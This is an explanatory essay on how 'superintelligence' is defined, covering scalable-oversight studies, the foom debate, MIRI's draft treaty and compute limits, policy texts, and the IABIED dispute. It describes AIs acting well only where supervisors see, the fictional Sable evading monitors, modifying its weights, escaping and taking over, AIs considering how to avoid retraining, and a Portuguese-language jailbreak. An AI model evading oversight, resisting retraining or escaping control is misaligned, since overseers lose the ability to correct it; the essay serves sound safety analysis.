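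Later, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for harm that an average score could hide. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, they gave strong models two aims that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. Some of these models behaved well in areas covered by their weak supervisor's knowledge and badly outside them. This became more common as the capability gap between the two models widened, and adding an intermediate model reduced it only partly. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured supervision with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They estimated that a chain of overseers would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 per cent of the time when the task was to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

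These results from games and classification tasks support the idea that oversight weakens as the capability gap between an AI and its supervisor grows, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. However, those tasks are very different from supervising an AI that runs a laboratory. The results also measure the AI's gap to its supervisor, which equals the step from the previous best system only if people trust that system enough to use it as the supervisor.

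### The rest of the world

An AI can also be far ahead of its competitors. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length whether one AI project could leave everybody else behind, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid improvement of itself.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to keep improving them until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

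Hanson's nearest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a skilled team and understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

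Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead tends to be larger if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

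Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, including "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself. He thought recursivity and the advantages of earlier success explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

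Their disagreement is about who ends up ahead of whom, and it does not settle how large any single step is. UberTool might make ten thousand small improvements, test each one carefully and still emerge far ahead of every other company, but none of its tools would be superintelligent under the gap-relative definition. Conversely, if every laboratory adopts the same breakthrough in the same month, each takes a large step beyond its previous system and none gains a lead. Harms sees no reason why several AIs could not improve rapidly side by side.

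The size of the step from the previous best system to a new one affects whether anyone understands the new system. People could fail to understand it even if no AI or company had enough of a lead over the rest of the world to seize power alone, and an AI or company could have such a lead even if people understood the system.

### The distance between ordinary and outstanding people

The remaining comparator is based on a gap in ability between people, rather than between AIs. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, published the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model sets out a series of milestones for its forecasts. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate research on AI software. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading specialists at almost every cognitive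 task. Artificial superintelligence is a higher milestone. In nearly all kinds of thinking, an AI at this level has a lead over the best humans that is "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional.

"2x greater" could mean twice or three times as large. The forecasters settle this in a formula for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher:

s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)].

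Here s is the number of standard deviations from the median, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a group is. To find s for an AI, the forecasters imagine drawing unlimited people from the process that produced the real group, as if from parallel Earths. They ask what share of those people the AI would beat, then convert that share to a number of standard deviations using a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

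This rule replaces the vague "much smarter" of older definitions with a specific, very large gap. Suppose the best researcher at a company is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The superintelligent researcher then has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, roughly one person in 10²⁰ is that far above the median, and 10²⁰ is about a billion times the number of people who have ever lived, so nobody can check the rule's upper end against a real person.

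For general superintelligence, the AI Futures Project adds a practical test. If the AI appeared in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of American remote-work jobs, at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. "Median professional" here means how well the median person would do if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would vary with the size of the profession and the ability of the people in it.

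Whether an AI outperforms all of humanity does not depend on how much better it is than the previous best AI. An AI could reach that level through many small improvements, or fall short after a very large one if the previous system was weak enough.

Other writers apply "superintelligence" to the group's lower milestones, SAR and TED-AI, which require far less than its own superintelligence milestone. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed things down. They described this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that they also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, and sums this up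 as a prediction of superintelligence. The blogger thezvi uses the word for both milestones in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

According to Tadepalli, who does not take a side, people who expect superintelligence to take longer usually doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would lead straight to an AI that matches top experts at everything. They argue that progress in other fields also depends on outside factors, such as whether anyone can collect the necessary data. If they are right, a single release could be a huge step in AI research but a small one in medicine. A gap-relative definition would then need to specify which step counts.

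A hypothetical example shows how far the four comparators can diverge. Suppose a new AI scores 100 on a suitable scale, and a lead of more than 20 points over another AI counts as large.

| What the new AI is compared with | Its score | Lead of the new AI | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best earlier system | 96 | 4 | No |
| The strongest AI that people trust | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| The best competitor elsewhere | 98 | 2 | No |
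| The best human, where the median professional scores 30 | 40 | 60, or six times the distance between those two people | Yes, since twice is enough |

### Cases the definition gets wrong

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 could do only poorly. This was one of the largest steps in the history of language models, so GPT-3 would count as superintelligent under any margin that ordinary large steps can meet. Yet it was well below a competent adult at most work and posed no danger to human control of the world. A margin high enough to exclude GPT-3 would also exclude similar steps at much higher levels of capability, which are the steps that worry people.

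When progress is gradual, this definition leads to the opposite mistake of excluding an AI that outperforms all of humanity. Suppose the margin is 20 and humanity as a whole scores 200. Laboratories start with an AI that scores 100 and improve it by 10 points per release. After thirty releases it scores 400, twice as much as humanity, but no release has qualified as superintelligence. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares this kind of progress to genetic engineering that makes each generation slightly more capable. The enhanced people would gradually come to hold more of the wealth and the important jobs, but there would be no moment at which somebody created "the superhuman". A definition that requires a single large step would still not be met after ordinary people had lost all their influence.

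Under this definition, an AI can also be superintelligent while an identical one built later is not. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI 50 points better than anything before it, then trains an exact equal a week later. Only the first is superintelligent, because the second is no better than the best system before it.

Skipping a release causes a similar problem. If successive models score 100, 110 and 120, each step is 10 points. If the laboratory cancels the middle model before building it, the step to the last model doubles to 20, although that model is the same. A laboratory would also double the size of its steps if it doubled its pace of progress and kept its old release dates. The research group METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.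 Should they be?* (2026), though the company redacted the most important evidence.

A defender of this definition can fairly say that skipping a release makes the next one riskier, because nobody has studied the missing model and people therefore know less about its successor. That is a good reason to count only the systems people have studied. But it also means the definition describes people's knowledge as much as the machine, and laboratories could exploit this. A company that wanted to avoid the superintelligence label could save a copy of its model every few days during training and run a quick test on each one. Each copy would then be only a tiny step beyond the last, even though the company would have learned almost nothing from the tests.

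### Adding a minimum level

The obvious repair is to require a minimum level of ability as well as a large step. System n is then superintelligent only if

cₙ − bₙ > m and cₙ > L,

where L is the minimum. With L set anywhere near the ability of the best human experts, GPT-3 no longer qualifies, and the definition again fits the ordinary idea that a superintelligence has to be well above people.

Someone still has to choose the minimum ability L, and the size of the step from the previous system doesn't help with that choice. The natural candidates are the ability of the best individuals, the ability of humanity as a whole, and whatever ability is enough to take over the world. Each is central to a rival definition. L then determines which systems are capable enough to matter, and the step requirement only picks out those that arrived abruptly. Anyone who adds L to the definition therefore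 concedes that a large step is not enough to make an AI superintelligent.

Even after the repair, an AI that passes L by small steps still fails the first condition, however capable it eventually becomes. Replacing "and" with "or" would count that AI as superintelligent, but would also count GPT-3 again.

A better fix keeps L and replaces bₙ with tₙ, the capability of the strongest AI that people trust to supervise the new one. The AI that climbs by 10 points at a time then qualifies once it is above L and more than m ahead of its overseer. A company can no longer avoid the label by saving extra copies during training, unless people trust one of those copies enough to make it a better overseer. Twins are classified the same way as long as people trust neither to supervise the other.

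Under this version, a laboratory could make an AI stop being superintelligent by building a better monitor, without changing the AI. That is hard to accept as a claim about the AI's intelligence, though it makes sense as a claim about how much danger people are in. The definition also requires someone to decide which AIs to trust. If they mistakenly trusted an overseer that was not on people's side, a dangerous system close to it in ability would not count as superintelligent.

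## Superintelligence as the ability to take over, and the wording used in policy

If the word "superintelligence" is meant to mark a danger, people could define it by that danger, as the effect-based definition does. They would then not need to estimate what humanity could achieve by pooling its efforts, or place successive AIs on a common scale.

### A treaty against AI that could destroy humanity

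The most developed example is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its Article II, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose thinking is so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

Under this wording, the destructive power has to come from the AI's thinking. A simple program that could launch nuclear missiles after a false alarm might kill billions of people, but it would not be a superintelligence because it can't plan.

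Destroying humanity is also different from taking over. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations might be able to release a lethal plague, but doing so would destroy the AI too. To take over, it would have to keep its own hardware running. The treaty's definition probably covers both kinds of AI, since one that had taken over could presumably then kill everyone.

The definition is almost useless as a legal test on its own. Inspectors can't safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity by letting it try, and an AI that does badly in a milder test may be hiding what it can do. Inspectors also can't verify what developers intend, because the head of a laboratory can always claim to want only a better chatbot.

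Another clause in Article II avoids this problem with a presumption. If a project lacks authorisation from the treaty's international agency and exceeds the limits in Article IV, the treaty's parties must assume that it aims to create superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model above those limits to discover drugs would therefore count as trying to build a superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. Inspectors only have to establish whether the agency authorised the project and how much computing power it used.

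The presumption could have serious consequences. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a fuller version of the agreement, credible evidence that somebody is trying to develop superintelligence would allow other countries to impose sanctions and, if nothing else worked, to carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

### Why the treaty counts computations

The limits are mostly stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs when training an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fuller version, in which developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train above 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

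Owners of more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia), or the equivalent, would also have to move them to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025. The treaty rates each one at 990 trillion operations per second, so a cluster exactly at the limit would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years of perfectly efficient running, to reach the banned level. It could reach the 10²² level in about a week, however, so an unmonitored cluster could still do some training that requires approval.

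MIRI chose to focus on controlling hardware because software is much harder to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Leading developers also need thousands of these chips, which makes a large project harder to hide.

None of these numbers follows from the definition, because nobody knows how much training would produce an AI that could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous. By their figures, developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025. The ban would cover both, though neither came close to being able to destroy humanity. It is this broad because it is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research.

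A fixed limit gives less protection over time, because better methods produce more capable AI from the same amount of training. The agreement therefore lets a technical body revise the thresholds and restricts research that would make training much more efficient.

So the effect-based definition explains what the treaty is for, while enforcement relies almost entirely on the computing limits. That may be why it matters little that MIRI's wording varies. In their introduction, Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which is much closer to Bostrom's definition than to Article II.

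### Takeover may need less than superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an AI might be able to take over without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense. In an online debate about the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence", one commenter pointed out that individual people have taken over much of the world many times, although they were smarter than those around them only in limited ways. A conqueror often just has to persuade one group after another that they will do better by cooperating, and an AI could do the same.

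The commenter suggested talking about "takeover-capable AI" instead. The phrase names what people are worried about without implying that the AI belongs to a different category of intelligence. It also leaves "superintelligence" free for comparisons of ability. People can then argue about whether a superintelligence would be takeover-capable, or whether a particular AI is takeover-capable but not superintelligent.

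Another participant preferred to ask whether an AI could become independent, meaning able to get energy, hardware and anything else it needed without further help from people. An AI with access to today's internet might do paid work online and order circuit boards by post, while one with only the technology of the 1800s might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer. Independence would be an earlier warning sign than the ability to take over, since an AI could support itself without being able to defeat anybody.

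In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a lower threshold. He says an AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

Carlsmith's definition combines two of the approaches. He compares the AI with the best individuals, as Bostrom did, but counts only domains in which great skill brings power. This excludes chess, because being brilliant at it doesn't make anyone powerful. Developers can test an AI against this definition one task at a time, without giving it a chance to take over. However, an AI could have advanced capability and still be far from able to overpower humanity. Carlsmith's definition doesn't assume that ability,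 which he treats as a separate step in his argument.

A related proposal, from *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, is to watch for "strategically superhuman agents", whose skills rival those of the most competitive human strategists. The essay is particularly concerned about attempts to build AI chief executives and presidents, because those jobs most obviously need such skills. It concedes that this threshold is as vague as other milestones but argues that it is closer to the central problem than "superintelligence" is.

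"Takeover-capable" also sounds like a yes-or-no property, though an AI's chance of success could be anywhere from almost zero to near certainty. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is more complicated. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation with people at 60. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p to it, so it will try only if p is above 0.6. An AI that values cooperation at only 20 will try once p passes 0.2.

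A complete effect-based definition must therefore specify a probability as well as a result. Most people would want to know about an AI with a 30 per cent chance of taking over, even if the AI would not attempt it at those odds.

### AIs that nobody can control and AIs that could build them

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *AI Control*, thinks that trying to control an AI becomes basically hopeless at some level of ability. He distinguishes AIs at that level from weaker superintelligent AIs, which he thinks could very likely build uncontrollable ones within months or years if they were given the resources or stole them. He doesn't think it is obvious that they could do it with very few resources.

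Because of that uncertainty, precautions against a weaker AI might work. People can guard the computers it would need, check the code it writes, and stop it from training a successor without permission. Those measures would fail against an AI that nobody can control, so people would have to avoid building one or be confident of its goals beforehand. If they mistook such an AI for a weaker one, they would rely on guards that it could get past. Treating a weaker AI as uncontrollable would also be a mistake, because people would give up useful precautions and lose its help with safety research.

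MIRI's definition blurs this distinction. An AI that could build a successor capable of destroying humanity could arguably plan and carry out the destruction itself, using the successor as its tool, if it could get hold of a data centre. The blurring hardly matters for MIRI's purposes, because the treaty would ban the steps towards both kinds of AI. But a laboratory that already has the weaker AI needs the distinction to decide how to guard it.

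The writer who coined "overwhelming superintelligence" worries about both kinds, though somewhat less about the weaker one, and would prefer that nobody build either until people understand alignment much better. The writer also worries about running large numbers of moderately superhuman AIs, each harmless alone. These AIs might steer more and more power towards themselves while staying very useful and never doing anything openly threatening.

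It isn't always clear what counts as one AI, either. Another commenter suggested counting copies together if they can coordinate, and comparing them with the part of human intelligence that humans can effectively coordinate. On this view, a thousand copies might be able to take over even if no single copy could, and a laboratory that tested only one copy would miss that ability.

### Whether the definition assumes its conclusion

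Harms, replying to Collier, described the "It" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier answered that such an AI could take over by definition, but that she saw no reason to think every misaligned superintelligence could. She thought takeover would involve many problems that more intelligence might not solve. The book's takeover story, for example, relies on advanced bioengineering, and the biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that it would work without a long series of real-world experiments. She named none of them, so this is weak evidence, but her objection points out that defining superintelligence this way can obscure the assumption that enough intelligence makes takeover possible.

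The objection is much weaker against a treaty. A treaty can ban superintelligence without claiming that it is possible, just as a country can ban any weapon that could destroy a continent without claiming that one could be built. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, banning it does no harm, although the accompanying limits on computing would still have drawbacks.

Defining superintelligence as AI that could take over causes more problems for forecasts. Suppose somebody uses this definition and predicts superintelligence for 2030 because AIs are improving quickly at mathematics and programming. They would also need separate evidence that excelling at those would let an AI defeat armies and governments.

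### The same AI in a different world

Collier also described taking over the world as a "two-place function", meaning that an AI's chance of success depends on both the AI and the world it faces. That world includes computer security, vaccine stocks, governments' willingness to act, and the other AIs that people can use to defend themselves. She argued that it makes no sense to name an IQ at which an AI becomes able to take over.

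An effect-based definition that mentions only a is therefore incomplete. Imagine that people in two countries' laboratories switch on the same AI, ten years apart. The first time, it might break into most of the world's important computers, but ten years later it would fail because defensive AIs had already repaired the flaws it needed.

One way to complete the definition is to judge whether an AI could take over the world as it was on a fixed date. Carlsmith uses today's world when he asks which tasks give power, and a treaty could use the world on the day it was signed. But this threshold would become misleading as defences improved or decayed. The alternative is to use the world at the time of each assessment. That tracks the danger better, but inspectors would have to reassess every AI after each large change, and an AI they had judged not to be superintelligent could become so because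 a government cut its security budget.

Collier thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AIs would outperform human experts but could not take over alone, and that what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to win against any response that people could realistically organise. If they are right, p(a, w) is close to 1 for every realistic w once a is large enough, so w stops mattering. Both positions could be true at different levels of ability, in which case the dispute is over how wide Collier's range is and how long AIs would spend in it.

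### Whether Dario Amodei believes in superintelligence

A 2026 dispute over Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows how easily people confuse an AI's ability with its effects. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AIs each as capable as an outstanding human expert. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless argued that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence (*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*).

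RobertM used "believing in superintelligence" to mean thinking that intelligence beyond the human level brings large returns, in the form of more ways to steer the world, and that it is practical to build systems that intelligent. His evidence was mostly indirect. He cited Amodei's wording in a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, in a 2016 paper, on a 2017 panel and in a 2024 essay, and added that several Anthropic employees had told him Amodei took superintelligence less seriously than they did.

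The clearest evidence came from a reader, who quoted an interview in which Amodei talked about "diminishing returns to intelligence". Amodei said that intelligence has an extremely high ceiling in chess and Go, but that in biology researchers at some point have to try things in the real world, and new medicines have to get through the regulatory system. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such problems than 100 million geniuses.

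Much of the disagreement is about experiments, and a simple formula helps to separate its parts. Suppose a research project takes

T = c/s + n × t,

where c is the time a human team would spend thinking, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, n is the number of experiments that have to follow one another, and t is how long each takes. If c is four years and the project needs six experiments of a year each, a human team finishes in ten years. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the four years to about a day and a half, but the project still takes six years. If better judgement lets the AI manage with two experiments, it takes two.

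Amodei's view is most plausible if n can't fall very far. His critics replied that nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data, so the number of experiments that humans need is a poor guide. One of them argued that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and that once those laws are established, experiments mainly save computation. Others answered that the laws don't specify the starting point, so nobody could work out what a dog is from physics alone.

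The critics also pointed out that human brains all run on about 20 watts, yet some people achieve far more than others, which suggests that the ceiling on intelligence is well above the human level. That argument is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how many years a much smarter mind would save in developing a drug.

Amodei's remarks also concern an AI that is trying to help. He said that AI can improve society only so fast if people want it done humanely, but he allowed that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars and build its own society with automated factories. A hostile AI might still have to run slow experiments to develop a new weapon, but it wouldn't wait for regulatory approval, and many of the delays Amodei described would disappear. Someone could agree with him about medicine and still expect a misaligned AI to take over quickly.

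Several readers rejected RobertM's title because AIs like Amodei's geniuses fit Bostrom's definition, which doesn't specify how fast the world will change. On that reading, Amodei believes in superintelligence but expects less from it. RobertM replied that he was using the word for a set of beliefs, and that he would gladly use a better name for the idea that vast differences in intelligence can produce seemingly magical results very quickly. Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses in “The Adolescence of Technology”*, instead treats Amodei as someone who expects superintelligence within a couple of years, and criticises him for not taking the chance of extinction seriously enough.

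RobertM and Shapira may barely disagree about what Amodei thinks. He expects superintelligence soon if the word means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans, but he seems much less convinced if it means AI that can quickly remake the world against people's wishes.

### How public texts use the word

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, so signatories could support the same sentence while having quite different machines in mind.

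The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helped to found the institute, defines superintelligence more clearly in his own policy essay, Keep the Future Human. Its section *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves the term for AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and outperforms "collective human expertise". Aguirre classes a system that matches or beats top experts at essentially every task as only "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suggests that dealing with a superintelligence would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

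Legislators have sometimes used a much lower threshold. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across most tasks, work autonomously for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. An AI that only matches people could therefore qualify, which neither Good nor Bostrom would have accepted. The definition also includes a possible effect of the AI, the loss of human control, alongside its abilities.

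On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump broadened the word further with an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Trump explained the choice by saying that "the word super is the best word of all" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). According to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, so it includes an ordinary spam filter.

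The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and make a board committee responsible for the process. Despite its title, the accord concerns companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced AIs of the day, so a company can't avoid the commitments by arguing that its model isn't superintelligent.

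The United States and China had also agreed that month to hold talks on AI. The American government called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither name specified a level of ability.

| Text | What "superintelligence" means in it | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, Article II | AI that could destroy humanity | An outcome |
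| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Humans, separately or together |
| Keep the Future Human | AI that far surpasses humans and outperforms their collective expertise | Humanity as a whole |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | AI that at least matches humans at most tasks, works autonomously and might escape control | Humans, plus an outcome |
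| Executive order of September 2026 | Any AI, as existing law defines it | None |
| White House accord | No threshold; the commitments concern frontier models | None |
| US–China dialogue | A name for talks about AI | None |

None of these texts defines superintelligence by its distance from the previous best AI. The term "frontier models" comes closest because it compares AIs with one another. But a frontier model only has to be among the best of its time, and may be barely better than the one before it.

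### After the renaming

The executive order binds only the executive branch, as the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* pointed out, so companies and private citizens can still use the old term. Arnold & Porter report that Trump later posted, on 8 October, that the White House considers anyone who uses "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he announced no penalties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on AI standards, has begun to update its communications.

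In late November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and a cost analysis. Companies could also challenge it in court as compelled speech.

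The order's most important provision for the meaning of the word gave Trump's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November, to send him a proposed legal definition of "super intelligence" and to advise whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI in existing law. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress can enact it. If Congress did, the choice of comparator would have legal consequences. For example, if it replaced the present definition of AI with something like Article II of MIRI's treaty, laws written for ordinary AI might stop applying to products that companies already sell.

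## Whether the argument for extinction needs a large step

Defining superintelligence as a large step makes the most sense if large steps are what make AI dangerous. If AI could just as easily wipe people out after years of small improvements, anyone relying on the definition would be watching for the wrong thing. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* set off a long argument about this. Critics thought its case for extinction worked only if an AI suddenly became far more capable than anything before it, while defenders thought it worked however gradually AI improved.

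Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, went through the book's case in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, using a summary by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. According to that summary, machines will eventually surpass people at everything. Developers train AIs without understanding the minds that result, so they can't make an AI share human values. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to want power and to get rid of people who might switch it off. And people have only one chance to get a superintelligence's values right. Harms argued that all of these points except the last hold however fast AI improves. Most of the exchange was therefore about the last point.

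### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI being trained by a fictional company named Galvanic. Galvanic has found a way to run much more of the AI's thinking in parallel. Sable also reasons mostly in long strings of numbers instead of English. Galvanic can't easily give up this kind of reasoning, because it makes AIs more capable and competitors would use it anyway. The company relies on other AIs to translate some of it into words. One night the engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours.

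During the night, Sable realises that it wants new skills and can get them by changing its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also finds a way round the training that should have stopped it from breaking out of the data centre. Galvanic's monitors miss all this because Sable's concepts have drifted away from human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the monitors to an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. The alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it won't go off once someone starts thinking about electricity and air pressure instead. Sable then escapes and carries out a plan to take over the world within months.

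Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example of a safeguard that failed to carry over. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get the recipes.

Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable well short of vast superintelligence until people had lost control, to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. But Clara Collier, whose critical review prompted his essay, read the same story as proof that the argument needs a large step. In her view, Sable wakes up overnight with an ability and a desire that no earlier AI had.

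A commenter who defended the book thought she had misread it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs had already thought about how to avoid retraining in 2024, so Sable's thoughts aren't new. Its plan is the first that works, but any story in which an AI eventually escapes must include a first successful plan, even if progress is gradual. The commenter conceded that progress would probably be somewhat smoother than in the story, and put Sable at around the 80th percentile of strangeness given current trends.

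Collier had also claimed that Sable invents its non-English reasoning, but the engineers built it in. Another participant pointed out that correcting this mistake doesn't help the book much, because Sable still develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its monitors at the same moment. That might not happen in a more gradual story.

The story would be easy to rewrite without the jump. Galvanic could let Sable think for one hour, then two, four, eight and finally sixteen, and study each run before starting the next. In a footnote to his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris says he thinks a real company would do something like this, if only for practical engineering reasons. But he adds that things probably still wouldn't have gone well for a company as careless as he expects real ones to be.

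Rewriting the story shows that the two sides disagree about whether the engineers could learn enough from the eight-hour run to make the sixteen-hour run safe. If they could, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs a large step. It doesn't need one if Sable behaves well for eight hours because it can't yet escape, and behaves badly after sixteen hours because it can.

### What Collier thought was missing

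In *More Was Possible*, Collier objected to the step from "one chance" to "certain failure". Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier accepted that people can hardly ever solve a difficult technical problem without learning from their mistakes. But she thought they could learn from them unless today's AIs were so different from a superintelligence that studying them taught nothing. She concluded that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

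Collier first directed this criticism at the intelligence explosion. Harms replied that an explosion doesn't have to break any trend. *AI 2027* predicts one by extending what its forecasters saw as the predictable course of AI development. Collier then admitted that she had overstated her point, but she still thought the book's story made no sense without a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

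Other reviewers had a similar impression. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as trying to broaden their old view, which involved a fairly sudden intelligence explosion, while still sounding as if they held it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommended the book, thought they really did imagine a single AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He said he had argued with them about it and still didn't understand why they believed it.

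Much of Collier's complaint was about certainty. She said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone would die. She thought the case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said he would be somewhat skeptical of anyone who became that confident just from reading it.

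That left them closer than their essays suggest, but Collier thought the remaining difference affected what people should do. If extinction is inevitable, people can only make sure nobody builds a superintelligence, but if it is merely possible, they have to compare risks and ask how earlier AIs might help. Another commenter added that the book's claim is about building superintelligence soon. MIRI states the condition in *The Problem*, where it expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

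Collier also objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe safeguards. They say an AI's "deep capabilities" must eventually defeat the "shallow tricks" people use to constrain it. She thought this was mostly a choice of adjectives. Calling a safeguard shallow implies that it will fail, without explaining how to recognise a deep one. It's a good objection, because without an independent way to tell the two apart, people can call any safeguard shallow after it breaks.

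The book's defender preferred to rely on its list of past failures. People have repeatedly trained AIs to behave one way and found them behaving another. The defender attributed this to the difficulty of the problem, since many talented people had worked on it for years. Collier answered that companies had fixed most of the failures once they tried. Her main example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist in 2023. Such open hostility had since become extremely rare.

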